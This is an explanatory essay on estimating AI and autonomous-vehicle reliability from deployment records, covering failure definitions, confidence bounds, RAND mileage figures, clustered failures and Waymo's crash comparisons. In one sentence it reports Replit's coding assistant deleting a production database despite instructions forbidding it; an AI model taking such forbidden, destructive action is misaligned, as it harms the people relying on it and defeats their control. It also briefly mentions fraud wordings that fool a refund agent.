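# Measuring the reliability of AI systems through large-scale deployment and continuous monitoring

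## What it means to measure reliability from use

The reliability of a system is the probability that it does its job under the conditions people expect it to work in. One way to estimate that probability is to put the system to work, record how much work it does and count how often it fails. Telephone engineers did this with their switching software in the 1980s, makers of industrial control systems use similar records to argue that their products are reliable, and developers of driverless cars now calculate crashes per mile. For most other AI systems, developers usually report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. These scores measure how well a model does on those tasks rather than how often it fails in use.

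Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to decide 100,000 refund requests a day. The agent is a program built around a language model that can look things up and take actions through software tools. For each request, it reads the customer's message, checks the order and the refund policy, then pays or refuses. The retailer mostly worries about paying people who aren't entitled to a refund, so it defines a failure as any such payment.

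### What a test score leaves out

Before launch, the retailer's engineers would test the agent on a few thousand old requests whose right answers they know and calculate the percentage it handles correctly. But they might choose many attempted frauds because easy cases teach them little, or take every request from one quiet month. In either case, they can't tell from the percentage how many wrong payments will go out per 100,000 requests in the week after Christmas. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists task sets that don't reflect real users' failures among the most common hidden causes of misleading agent scores. A vague task or a brittle marking scheme can also make a strong agent look weak.

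An average also hides how a system fails. Two agents may each fail a fifth of their tasks, but if one fails the same fifth every time, its owner can learn to send those tasks to a person, which is not possible when the failures change from run to run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference by running every task several times. An agent gets full marks on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and none if it succeeds half the time. They applied this and eleven other metrics to 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of the agent benchmark CORE-Bench, found in a small sample that the more accurate agents were also more consistent, so accuracy and consistency may well be correlated to some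 extent.

Reliability also depends on how severe the failures are, but a plain success rate gives a badly formatted answer the same weight as a deleted file. Rabanser and colleagues point to two systems that internal assessments had judged capable: Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and a New York City chatbot that gave illegal business advice.

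Repeated runs and better metrics fix some of these problems, but a benchmark still measures performance on tasks that researchers selected. A failure rate in use is the share of customers' actual requests that the system fails, so it reflects how often customers send each kind of request.

### The parts of a reliability claim

According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and documented evidence.

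A failure is an outcome or action that meets a written definition of what is unacceptable, fixed in advance. In a case decided by a British Columbia tribunal in 2024, Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. If the airline had counted only crashes and timeouts as failures, it would have recorded that conversation as a success. Without a definition fixed in advance, whoever counts the failures will find reasons to excuse the awkward cases.

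Pan and colleagues would also count it as a failure when a system behaves unacceptably on the way to a correct result, such as by breaching privacy or taking an unauthorised action, which seems right. They would also count a correct answer that rests on unsound reasoning. That takes much more work to measure, because somebody has to judge the reasoning behind every correct answer, and they warn that a model's fluent written reasoning can be an after-the-fact account. The refund definition covers only outcomes. It also leaves out honest customers whom the agent wrongly turns away, so a retailer that cares about them needs a second definition with its own rate.

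A failure is also distinct from a bug. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, John D. Musa, a founder of software reliability engineering, defines a failure as system behaviour that departs from what users need, and a fault as the defect in the program that causes it. One fault may cause thousands of failures or none, depending on how often users run into it.

Exposure is the amount of use that a failure count covers, and the failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure. The unit of exposure should reflect the work the system does. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest using miles for vehicles and the number of calls to the algorithm for many other AI applications, rather than calendar time. For the refund agent, the unit is the number of requests it decides.

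California's road-testing records show what happens without a denominator. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements, occasions on which a test car left autonomous mode, that four companies reported between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 of them, the most of any company, and also the lowest rate, at 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox had only 58, at 0.593 per thousand miles. A league table of raw counts would have put Waymo last. (Even the rates say little about crashes, since a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over.)

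Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools, places and permissions for which the claim holds. The vehicle industry calls them the "operational design domain", which for a driverless car might mean certain streets in certain weather. The refund agent's conditions might be domestic customers, orders below some value and messages in English. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) requires the distribution of inputs in future use to be identical to that in past use. Its example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. That combination never appears in the old operating record. A new customer's data occasionally includes it, and each time the software stops doing its critical job, even though the new inputs match the old ones in every other respect.

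Almost nobody running an AI service could meet that standard. Pan and colleagues say more loosely that evidence holds while conditions stay "materially unchanged". That wording is usable, but someone has to decide which changes are material, and the maintenance-mode story shows how badly that judgement can go wrong.

The configuration is the exact combination of model, prompt, tools, data sources and safeguards in use at a given time. If a retailer rewrites the agent's instructions, the configuration changes even if the model stays the same, and the record from before the change may no longer apply.

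A reliability claim is a statement that the failure rate of a configuration, under stated operating conditions, is below a given value with a given confidence. Confidence reflects how unlikely such a good record would be if the true failure rate were higher than claimed. "Our refund agent is 99% accurate" is not yet a reliability claim because it omits which configuration of the agent was measured, which requests it handled, how many there were, and what counted as an error.

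### From telephone switches to driverless cars

It isn't obvious that software should have a failure rate at all. Code doesn't wear out, and a fault in it is there from the first day. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why the idea still makes sense. The outside world feeds a program a varying stream of inputs, some of those inputs trigger a fault, and so failures arrive in a random-looking sequence although the program never changes. (The two NASA researchers were pessimists about the uses of this: they argued that no practical amount of testing could confirm the extremely low rates that life-critical systems need.)

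Cusick (2019), in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering*, dates the first software reliability model to 1967 and finds that by a NATO conference on software engineering a year later, people were already having the field's main dispute, over whether a program's quality can be established after it is written. Edsger Dijkstra told the conference that it could not, because the ability to convince anyone of a program's quality depended on its structure and design. The participants Llewelyn and Wickens complained that customers had to buy software "almost as an act of faith in the supplier". They wanted to measure its performance by experiment, with enough experiments to reach the required degree of confidence.

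Musa, then a software manager at Bell Labs, took the experimental side in 1973. His central tool is the operational profile, a list of everything a product does and how often users ask for each thing. In his example, a call-forwarding service adapted from an AT&T project, fax handling received 85 of the 500 test cases, or 17 percent, to match its share of use. A test set built this way comes much closer to measuring a failure rate than an ordinary benchmark does, as long as the proportions stay accurate. Bell Labs researchers also worked with field records. *Using Software Reliability Models to Predict Field Failure Rates* (1988) applied a model that Musa developed with K. Okumoto to the early field use of AT&T's electronic switching systems, which had several million lines of code. *Experiences with Software Reliability Measurement* (1989) describes failures per thousand hours of program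 execution as a common way to specify reliability.

Safety engineers meanwhile had their own version, the "proven in use" argument, which appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, and in EN 50129, a railway standard. As *Proven In Use* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes it, a component can be used in a new system if it has a huge number of operating hours and few enough safety-relevant failures. Engineers historically relied on this argument to bring existing components under new standards. It fails when the new use differs from the old one in a way that matters. The classic case is the Ariane 5 rocket, whose builders reused a navigation system from Ariane 4 because of its record and lost flight 501. Citing assessors' anecdotes, Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers want to derive a safety level just from the numbers in their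 operating logs. The two think this generally won't work.

Machine learning gave engineers a new reason to measure reliability experimentally. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, observe that it rules out most of the established methods of gaining assurance, because engineers can't yet prove a learned system's design correct as they might hope to with simpler software. Dijkstra's approach is therefore mostly unavailable, and engineers have to rely more on evidence from operation. Developers of autonomous vehicles were already collecting such evidence on public roads, with a safety driver ready to take over, and Waymo's cars had covered more than 20 million autonomous miles by the time of that paper. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation study *Driving to safety*, examined the proposal to test-drive such vehicles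 in real traffic and compare them statistically with human drivers. They calculated that showing the vehicles' reliability on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. In a companion commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) concluded that "widespread deployment will be the true test".

Driving is unusually well suited to this method. An odometer records exposure whether or not anything goes wrong, and a crash leaves damage and often an injured person with good reason to report it. Public authorities have also long counted crashes and deaths among people driving the same roads. Those counts provide a human comparison rate, which is the failure rate of people doing the same work under matching conditions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reproduces RAND figures of 1.09 deaths and 190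 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers. Its estimate for all crashes, reported or not, is 382, which suggests that even this record misses about half of all crashes, mostly minor ones.

When an AI agent handles a retailer's refunds, the server logs record every request, so the retailer can count how many the agent has processed. Counting its mistakes is harder, because a wrong payment leaves no obvious sign and the person who received it has good reason not to report it. Comparing the agent with human clerks is also difficult unless the retailer once audited the clerks, since otherwise nobody knows how often they paid the wrong people.

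### The chain of steps

Musa's procedure for software had six activities, starting with listing the systems to test and ending with deciding whether to release, and it collected field data mainly to improve the next version. Measuring reliability from deployment moves the main count to after release, when users supply the test cases. The work then runs in this order, which matters because no later step can make up for something left out of an earlier one.

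1. Define the failure. For refunds this means settling in writing, before anyone looks at results, what "entitled" means for a customer who is one day past the deadline, or for a parcel that turns up after the money has gone out.

2. Record exposure. The retailer logs every request the agent decides, including the great majority that go well, and notes the configuration and the type of request each time. If it keeps only complaints, it has stories about failures and no rate.

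3. Detect failures. A grader, which can be a person, a rule or another AI model, decides whether a given payment was a failure. For their statistical method, Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection, with every failure caught and no false alarms. A refund desk won't manage that, so it has to find out how many failures its graders miss.

4. Estimate the rate, together with the highest rate that the record still leaves plausible. The simplest model, which Zhao and colleagues use for cars, gives every mile the same chance of failure and treats each mile as independent of the rest. They call this an acceptable approximation in many practical scenarios. Refunds may strain it, because a fraudster who finds a wording that works will send it again and tell his friends, and the failures will come in bunches.

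5. Compare the rate with something. Human clerks are the natural choice, provided they handled the same kind of request. If the retailer passes its hardest cases to people and leaves the easy ones to the agent, the agent will look better than it is.

6. Update the estimate. A new model, a new prompt, a change in refund policy or a new kind of fraud can each make part of the old record irrelevant, and the retailer then has to work out which part and start collecting again. The car in Zhao and colleagues' simplest model is a finalised version driving in unchanging conditions, and they note that in practice developers update their vehicles while the road testing is still going on.

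## How much operation a reliability claim requires

Suppose the retailer wants to claim that its refund agent makes at most one wrong payment per 100,000 requests, and the agent has made none so far. That record could be luck. An agent that averages one failure per 100,000 requests and handles 100,000 requests a day will have no failures on more than a third of days. The retailer needs to know how many requests the agent must handle without a failure before luck is an unlikely explanation.

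### A record without failures

Let $F$ be the probability that the agent fails on any one request and $R = 1 - F$ the probability that it doesn't. If requests are independent, the probability of getting through $n$ of them without a failure is $R^n$. For an agent that handles 100,000 requests a day and fails on average once per 100,000, the probability of no failures is 37% after one day, 14% after two and 5% after three.

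So after three clean days the retailer can reason as follows: if the true failure rate were 1 in 100,000 or higher, a record this good would turn up at most one time in 20. That is what 95% confidence means here. Kalra and Paddock write the confidence $C$ as

$$C = 1 - R^n$$

and solve for the number of failure-free miles, or in our case requests, that a claim needs:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

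At 95% confidence, $n$ is about $3/F$ when $F$ is small, because $\ln(1-F)$ is almost exactly $-F$ and $\ln(0.05)$ is very close to $-3$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A target of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 failure-free requests, which takes the retailer three days. A target of 1 in 10 million needs about 30 million, or 300 days, and a target of 1 in a billion needs about 3 billion, or 82 years.

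The multiplier is 4.6 for 99% confidence and 0.7 for 50% confidence. According to Kalra and Paddock, the car industry sometimes uses the 50% level for vehicle components. At that level, the retailer could make its claim before the end of the first day, but an agent exactly at the limit would pass the test half the time.

The 95% means that an agent that falls short of its target would have three clean days at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the agent meets its target, so a retailer with strong reasons to distrust the agent beforehand should still distrust it somewhat afterward.

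*Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) plans a road test in the same way. It uses driving data to estimate that human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco cause one crash per 30,829 miles. To show with 95% confidence that they cause crashes no more often than that, driverless cars would have to cover 92,355 miles, about three times as far, on the same kind of streets without causing a crash.

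The rule applies separately to each group of cases someone wants to make a claim about. If gift-card refunds make up 1% of requests, the retailer sees 1,000 of them a day. To claim a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for gift-card refunds alone, it has to wait 300 days.

### Allowing for some failures

A run with no failures is the quickest way to demonstrate reliability, but an acceptable agent will often fail this test. Suppose an agent's true rate of wrong payments is 1 in 200,000, half the target rate. Over 300,000 requests it will make 1.5 wrong payments on average and has only a 22% chance of making none, so the retailer would reject it nearly four times out of five.

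In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) plan tests by choosing the number of vehicles, the test period for each and the maximum number of failures allowed. They look for combinations that keep both the producer's risk (the chance of rejecting a good product) and the consumer's risk (the chance of passing a bad one) low without making the test too long.

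To allow for failures, the retailer needs the probability of any given number of them. If each of $n$ requests fails independently with probability $F$, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k \text{ failures}) = \binom{n}{k} F^k (1-F)^{n-k}$$

When $n$ is large and $F$ is small, this is almost identical to the Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of failures, $m = nF$:

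$$P(k \text{ failures}) = \frac{e^{-m}\, m^k}{k!}$$

After seeing $k$ failures, the retailer finds the value of $m$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. Dividing that value by $n$ gives the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence. The table shows how many requests it takes to bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, and the probability that an agent with half that failure rate passes.

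| Failures allowed | $m$ at 95% confidence | Requests needed | Days | Chance that an agent twice as good as the target passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 300,000 | 3 | 22% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 474,000 | 4.7 | 31% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 630,000 | 6.3 | 39% |
| 5 | 10.51 | 1,051,000 | 10.5 | 57% |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1,696,000 | 17 | 77% |

In every row, an agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. The longer tests give good agents a much better chance of passing without making it easier for bad ones to pass.

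The retailer has to choose a row before it starts. If it insists on three clean days but restarts the clock after every wrong payment, it will eventually get a clean run however unreliable the agent is. An agent exactly at the limit would take about 19 days on average to produce one. Restarting is legitimate if somebody has repaired the agent, because the earlier failures then belong to a different configuration. If nobody has changed the agent, those failures still count.

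### The RAND figures

Kalra and Paddock's main benchmark was the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives the required distance, 275 million miles without a death. They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. When they wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years.

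That is the mileage for showing that the rate is below the human one if nobody dies. Estimating the rate to a given precision takes far longer. If a fleet has $x$ failures in $n$ miles, its estimated rate is $x/n$. A Poisson count of about $x$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{x}$, so the 95% confidence interval runs from $x - 1.96\sqrt{x}$ to $x + 1.96\sqrt{x}$, divided by $n$. As a fraction of the estimate, the margin of error is $1.96/\sqrt{x}$. Setting that to 20% gives

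$$x = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 96$$

Precision depends only on the number of failures observed, so a safer car must drive farther before its failure rate can be measured equally precisely. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the hypothetical fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths, which would take about 400 years.

Estimating the refund agent's failure rate to within 20% also requires 96 failures. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that takes 9.6 million requests, or 96 days at 100,000 requests a day. Halving the margin of error to 10% would take four times as long. The retailer can afford these failures: if the average refund is 40 dollars, 96 wrong payments cost it less than 4,000 dollars. Measuring a car's fatality rate this way would be unacceptable, because 96 people would have to die during the test.

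Kalra and Paddock also calculated what it would take to show that driverless cars are safer than people. The answer depends on how much safer they really are, so the two had to assume something, and their main example is a death rate 20% below the human one. With human rate $H$ and true vehicle rate $\lambda$, the mileage is

$$n = \lambda \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta}}{H - \lambda}\right)^2$$

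Here $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and $z_{1-\beta}$ sets the power of the test, which is the probability that the cars pass if they really are 20% safer. Without $z_{1-\beta}$, the answer is 5 billion miles and the power is 50%, so cars that are 20% safer would fail the test half the time. For 80% power, $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.842 and the answer is a little over 11 billion miles, or 518 years. Both numbers appear in the RAND report and in the journal edition, so anyone quoting either should also give the power.

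Over those 11 billion miles, the cars would kill about 99 people and human drivers would kill about 124. The test has to detect that difference, and smaller differences are harder to detect. For an improvement of only 5%, Kalra and Paddock estimate that the test would require 215 billion miles.

But the formula shouldn't be used for very large improvements, because it relies on a normal approximation that RAND recommends when more than 30 failures are expected. For cars that are 80% safer than people, it gives about 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million needed even with no deaths. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 580 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed. That is still about one twentieth of the figure for a 20% improvement, so if a technology is much safer than people, testing could demonstrate that far sooner than RAND's headline numbers suggest.

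Here are the RAND results beside those for the refund agent, assuming for the last row that human clerks also make one wrong payment per 100,000 requests.

| What the record has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) | Wrong refunds (1 per 100,000 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million | 300,000 requests (3 days) |
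| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million | 9.6 million requests (96 days) |
| A rate 20% better than people's, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million | 12.4 million requests (124 days) |

The comparison with people understates the miles needed because it treats the human rate as known. Kalra and Paddock point out that one year's deaths are only an estimate, that people underreport crashes and injuries, and that the rate changes over time (it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994). A weaker claim, such as that the cars are at most slightly worse than people, would require fewer miles.

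The choice of human data can affect the required mileage as much as the statistics do. Jäger and colleagues combined the records of two groups of ride-hail vehicles to get their requirement of 92,355 miles. When they used only the larger group, which hadn't recorded all its crashes, the human drivers looked safer and the requirement rose to 165,646 miles.

### When the assumptions fail

All these numbers depend on the same assumptions: failures are independent, the failure rate stays constant, past use resembles future use, and somebody notices every failure.

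Wrong refunds are probably the least independent failures, because fraudsters reuse wordings that work. Suppose each wording gets exactly eight payments out of the agent before the retailer blocks it. If the retailer counts 96 wrong payments over 96 days, they come from only 12 independent incidents. A count of 12 has a standard deviation of about 3.5 incidents, or 28 payments, compared with about 10 payments if all 96 failures were independent. The 95% interval is therefore roughly 42 to 150 payments, a margin of 57%. The simple formula, which assumes independent payments, gives 77 to 115, a margin of 20%.

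Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning that the counts vary more than counts of independent random events would. For a Poisson count, the variance equals the mean. Here the variance is eight times the mean, so the interval is about 2.8 ($\sqrt{8}$) times as wide. To get back to 20%, the retailer would need 96 incidents, which would take 768 days.

Uneven clusters raise the variance further. If half the wordings work once and the other half work 15 times, the average is still eight payments per wording, but the variance rises to about 14 times the mean because a few large incidents dominate the total.

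Clustering also makes a clean record weaker evidence of reliability. If wrong payments come in groups of eight and the long-run rate is 1 in 100,000, an incident starts on average once per 800,000 requests. The chance of three clean days is then 69%, compared with 5% under the simple formula. The retailer would need 24 clean days, rather than three, to make the same claim.

Once the retailer has recorded some failures, it can check whether they come in groups by dividing the variance of its daily failure counts by their mean. The result should be close to 1 if the failures are independent, and in the example it would be about 8. Weekly counts are better if a burst of fraud lasts several days. If there have been no failures, the retailer can't calculate this ratio and has to judge from what it knows about fraud whether failures would come in groups. Counting incidents instead of payments is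 a reasonable precaution.

The failure rate also has to stay constant. Butler and Finelli note that if it varies over time, the tester has to estimate a whole curve instead of a single number, which takes even more testing. Zheng and colleagues use a constant rate only when nobody improves the vehicles during the test, and otherwise model the rate as changing. In the journal edition, Kalra and Paddock add that developers will probably improve their cars as testing exposes faults. They say these changes to the technology may increase the mileage needed, even though the cars are getting better.

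Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for system safety specialists, goes further, arguing that every changed line of code or neural-network parameter invalidates a claim based on operating hours. His example is the Cloudflare outage of July 2019, in which one bad firewall rule took down a large part of the internet. This seems too strict as a general rule, since correcting a typo in the agent's confirmation email shouldn't invalidate the retailer's record. But the Cloudflare case shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, and deciding how much of an old record still applies after an update requires a separate argument.

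A failure rate is an average over a mix of cases, so it can change even if the agent doesn't. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 1 in 1,000 claims about lost parcels and makes no other mistakes. In a quiet month, lost parcels make up 0.5% of requests, and the overall failure rate is 1 in 200,000, which is within the target. After Christmas they make up 5%, and the rate rises to 1 in 20,000. However much data the retailer collected in the quiet month, it could not have predicted this rise without looking at lost parcels separately.

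Finally, the formulas require a count of all the failures that happened, but the retailer can count only the ones its graders found. If the graders find half of the failures, a clean record has to be twice as long, six days instead of three. Without knowing what share they find, the retailer can't work out how long the record should be.

### Rates too low to test for

Some systems need failure rates far lower than any in the refund example. According to Butler and Finelli, designers of life-critical systems such as aircraft controls have traditionally aimed for a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, between failures. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for one failure to 114 years,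 but Butler and Finelli say that cost rarely allows testing more than ten copies.

They then examined two ways around the problem. One is to repair faults, measure how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. For a program that other researchers had tested, the failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 to about 0.0008 over six recorded stages of debugging. A curve through those points would reach the level required of a flight-control system after 23 bugs were removed. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program in real time.

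The other approach is redundancy, in which, for example, three teams write the same program separately and the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can verify the independence. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, the system would be about a thousand times worse than calculated, and a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failures. In one experiment, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict.

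A retailer that has a second model approve every payment is assuming that the two models' errors are independent. If they are, and each model lets through one bad request in 1,000, then only one in a million will get past both. But a story that fools one language model may well fool the other.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. A system that gets one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could be tested on the equivalent of its million years of operation in about 16 months. Software that handles requests may qualify, since a developer can replay old requests faster than customers send new ones, but somebody also has to determine whether each answer is right, which Butler and Finelli point out often takes longer than producing it.

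Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion by asking how much operating experience should change someone's existing beliefs. If someone starts with no view about the failure rate and treats every possible rate as equally likely, then after $n$ clean requests they should give only even odds that the next $n$ will also be clean. A clean record therefore supports predictions about roughly as many future requests as it contains, but provides very little evidence about a thousand times as many.

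They used commercial aviation as an example. To be confident of fewer than one accident per billion hours, an airliner's makers would have to be nearly that confident before the first flight, because the limited flying before certification adds almost nothing to that confidence. The two also argued that the other available evidence didn't justify such confidence. Prior evidence does help support more modest reliability claims, and a technique called conservative Bayesian inference can combine it with an operating record.

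Standards writers seem to have accepted the problem without solving it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at the standard's strictest safety level, while another recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What a large fleet changes

Using more cars would shorten RAND's 400 years. Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, made this point in December 2025, in the exchange that Chambers was answering, and called the 400-year calculation "just silly". If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day at 25 miles per hour, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

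Jones's arithmetic is right, and the industry has moved in the direction he described since 2016. Waymo's cars alone have now driven well over 100 million miles with no human driver. But Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking a different question, whether test-driving could justify allowing these cars onto the roads in large numbers. By the time 100,000 cars are in daily use, somebody has already allowed it. He compared this with aviation, where the statistics show that most large airliners have turned out to be safe, but a regulator certifying a new type has to judge whether it is one of the few that will kill many passengers before anyone fixes the design.

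I would put more weight on what the extra cars leave untouched.

A bigger fleet collects miles faster, but every formula above still assumes a constant rate and unchanging use. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post in the same discussion, says that each software update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate earlier experience, as may each change in the streets the cars drive on. He adds that companies have an incentive to choose a human baseline that makes their cars look good, for instance by comparing their cars' low-risk driving with an average that includes high-risk driving. A good overall rate can also hide a concentration of harm on particular people. A larger fleet solves none of these problems and may make clustering worse, since cars that run the same software have the same faults.

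The same holds for the refund agent. Suppose a vendor supplies it to 1,000 retailers, which together send it 100 million requests a day. The 30 million clean requests needed for a target of 1 in 10 million now take about seven hours instead of 300 days. But seven hours don't cover seasonal changes such as Christmas, and the result is an average over 1,000 sets of instructions, refund policies and customers. A retailer with an unusual policy still has only its own 100,000 requests a day as evidence.

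## What driverless cars have shown over 270 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is nearly the 275 million miles that RAND's formula requires to show that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than human drivers'. But the formula assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes that involved Waymo's cars. Waymo's evidence on injuries is much stronger. On its data hub, *Waymo Safety Impact*, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. These were the newest figures on the hub in late November 2026.

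### From a collision to a crash rate

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of cars with automated driving systems. The rule, called the Standing General Order, applies if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) explains that NHTSA mainly wanted to find defects and order recalls. At first companies had to report any physical contact, and one reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Since June 2025 the order has set a minimum amount of property damage, close to the minimum for police reports by human drivers.

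That change distorts comparisons of raw crash counts over time. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of this drop probably comes from the new threshold, because many scrapes that counted in 2023 no longer do. Waymo's headline figures avoid the problem by including only crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag, which companies have had to report all along.

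Waymo then drops crashes in which its own car was legally parked or made no contact, because police records don't count such a car as a vehicle in the crash. For the most severe category, "serious injury or worse", it requests the police report on every crash with an alleged serious injury or death. Waymo counts the crash if the police recorded anyone as killed or incapacitated, whether or not that person was in the Waymo and regardless of who was at fault. If the police report doesn't arrive before publication, Waymo lists the case as "unknown", so the count for recent months may rise later.

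The denominator is rider-only miles, which are miles a car drives with no human driver in it, whether or not it carries a passenger. No federal rule requires companies to disclose mileage, but Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage for each city. It also publishes the federal report number of every crash it counted, so outsiders can look up the reports and redo the calculation.

### The human comparison rate

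Kristofer Kusano, a safety researcher at Waymo, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the company knows exactly when and where its cars drove (*Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, 2026). "For humans, it's not as easy," he said. To estimate the human crash rate, his team starts with state records of police-reported crashes and state estimates of how far people drive. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars use, in the counties where Waymo operates. The comparison excludes freeway driving by both humans and Waymo.

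Comparing driverless cars with human drivers fairly requires counting crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that also crashed after 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as those drivers if it were compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo uses the rate for vehicles.

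NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo's researchers scale up the human rate for injury crashes to compensate. They don't scale up the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. With the correction, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, compared with Waymo's 183, a reduction of 82%. Without it, they would have had about 696, and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo acknowledges that 32% is a national estimate, that under-reporting may differ between cities, and that it has no simple way to put a margin of error on the number.

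The last adjustment accounts for where in each city the cars drive. Suppose people crash ten times per million miles downtown and twice per million miles in the suburbs. If a fifth of all driving is downtown, the city's average is 3.6. But if a taxi company does 70% of its driving downtown, the human rate for the same mix of miles is 7.6, more than twice the average. Waymo divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. The human rate therefore changes between releases. For serious injuries, it was 0.23 crashes per million miles in the March 2026 data and 0.21 in the June data.

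This adjustment seems right in principle, but it makes the result depend, perhaps heavily, on estimates of human mileage in small areas. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban region including Oakland and did not correct for unreported crashes, estimate it at 1.27. Without its 32% correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure would be about 4.6, still 3.6 times theirs. The two estimates also cover different years, but the difference in area presumably accounts for most of the gap.

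### The published results

Waymo's researchers made the first of these comparisons at 7.1 million miles. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (2024), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. Kusano and other colleagues then studied 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which separated crashes into 11 types. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that, in this study, Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections.

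Later releases on the hub use the same method. The reduction in serious-injury crashes was 92% in Waymo's release at 170 million miles and 94% in the March 2026 data, at 220.6 million miles. The table shows the June data. Its last column isn't on the hub, but it can be calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes there.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo's crashes against expected |
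|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 against 58 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 against 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 against 1,024 |

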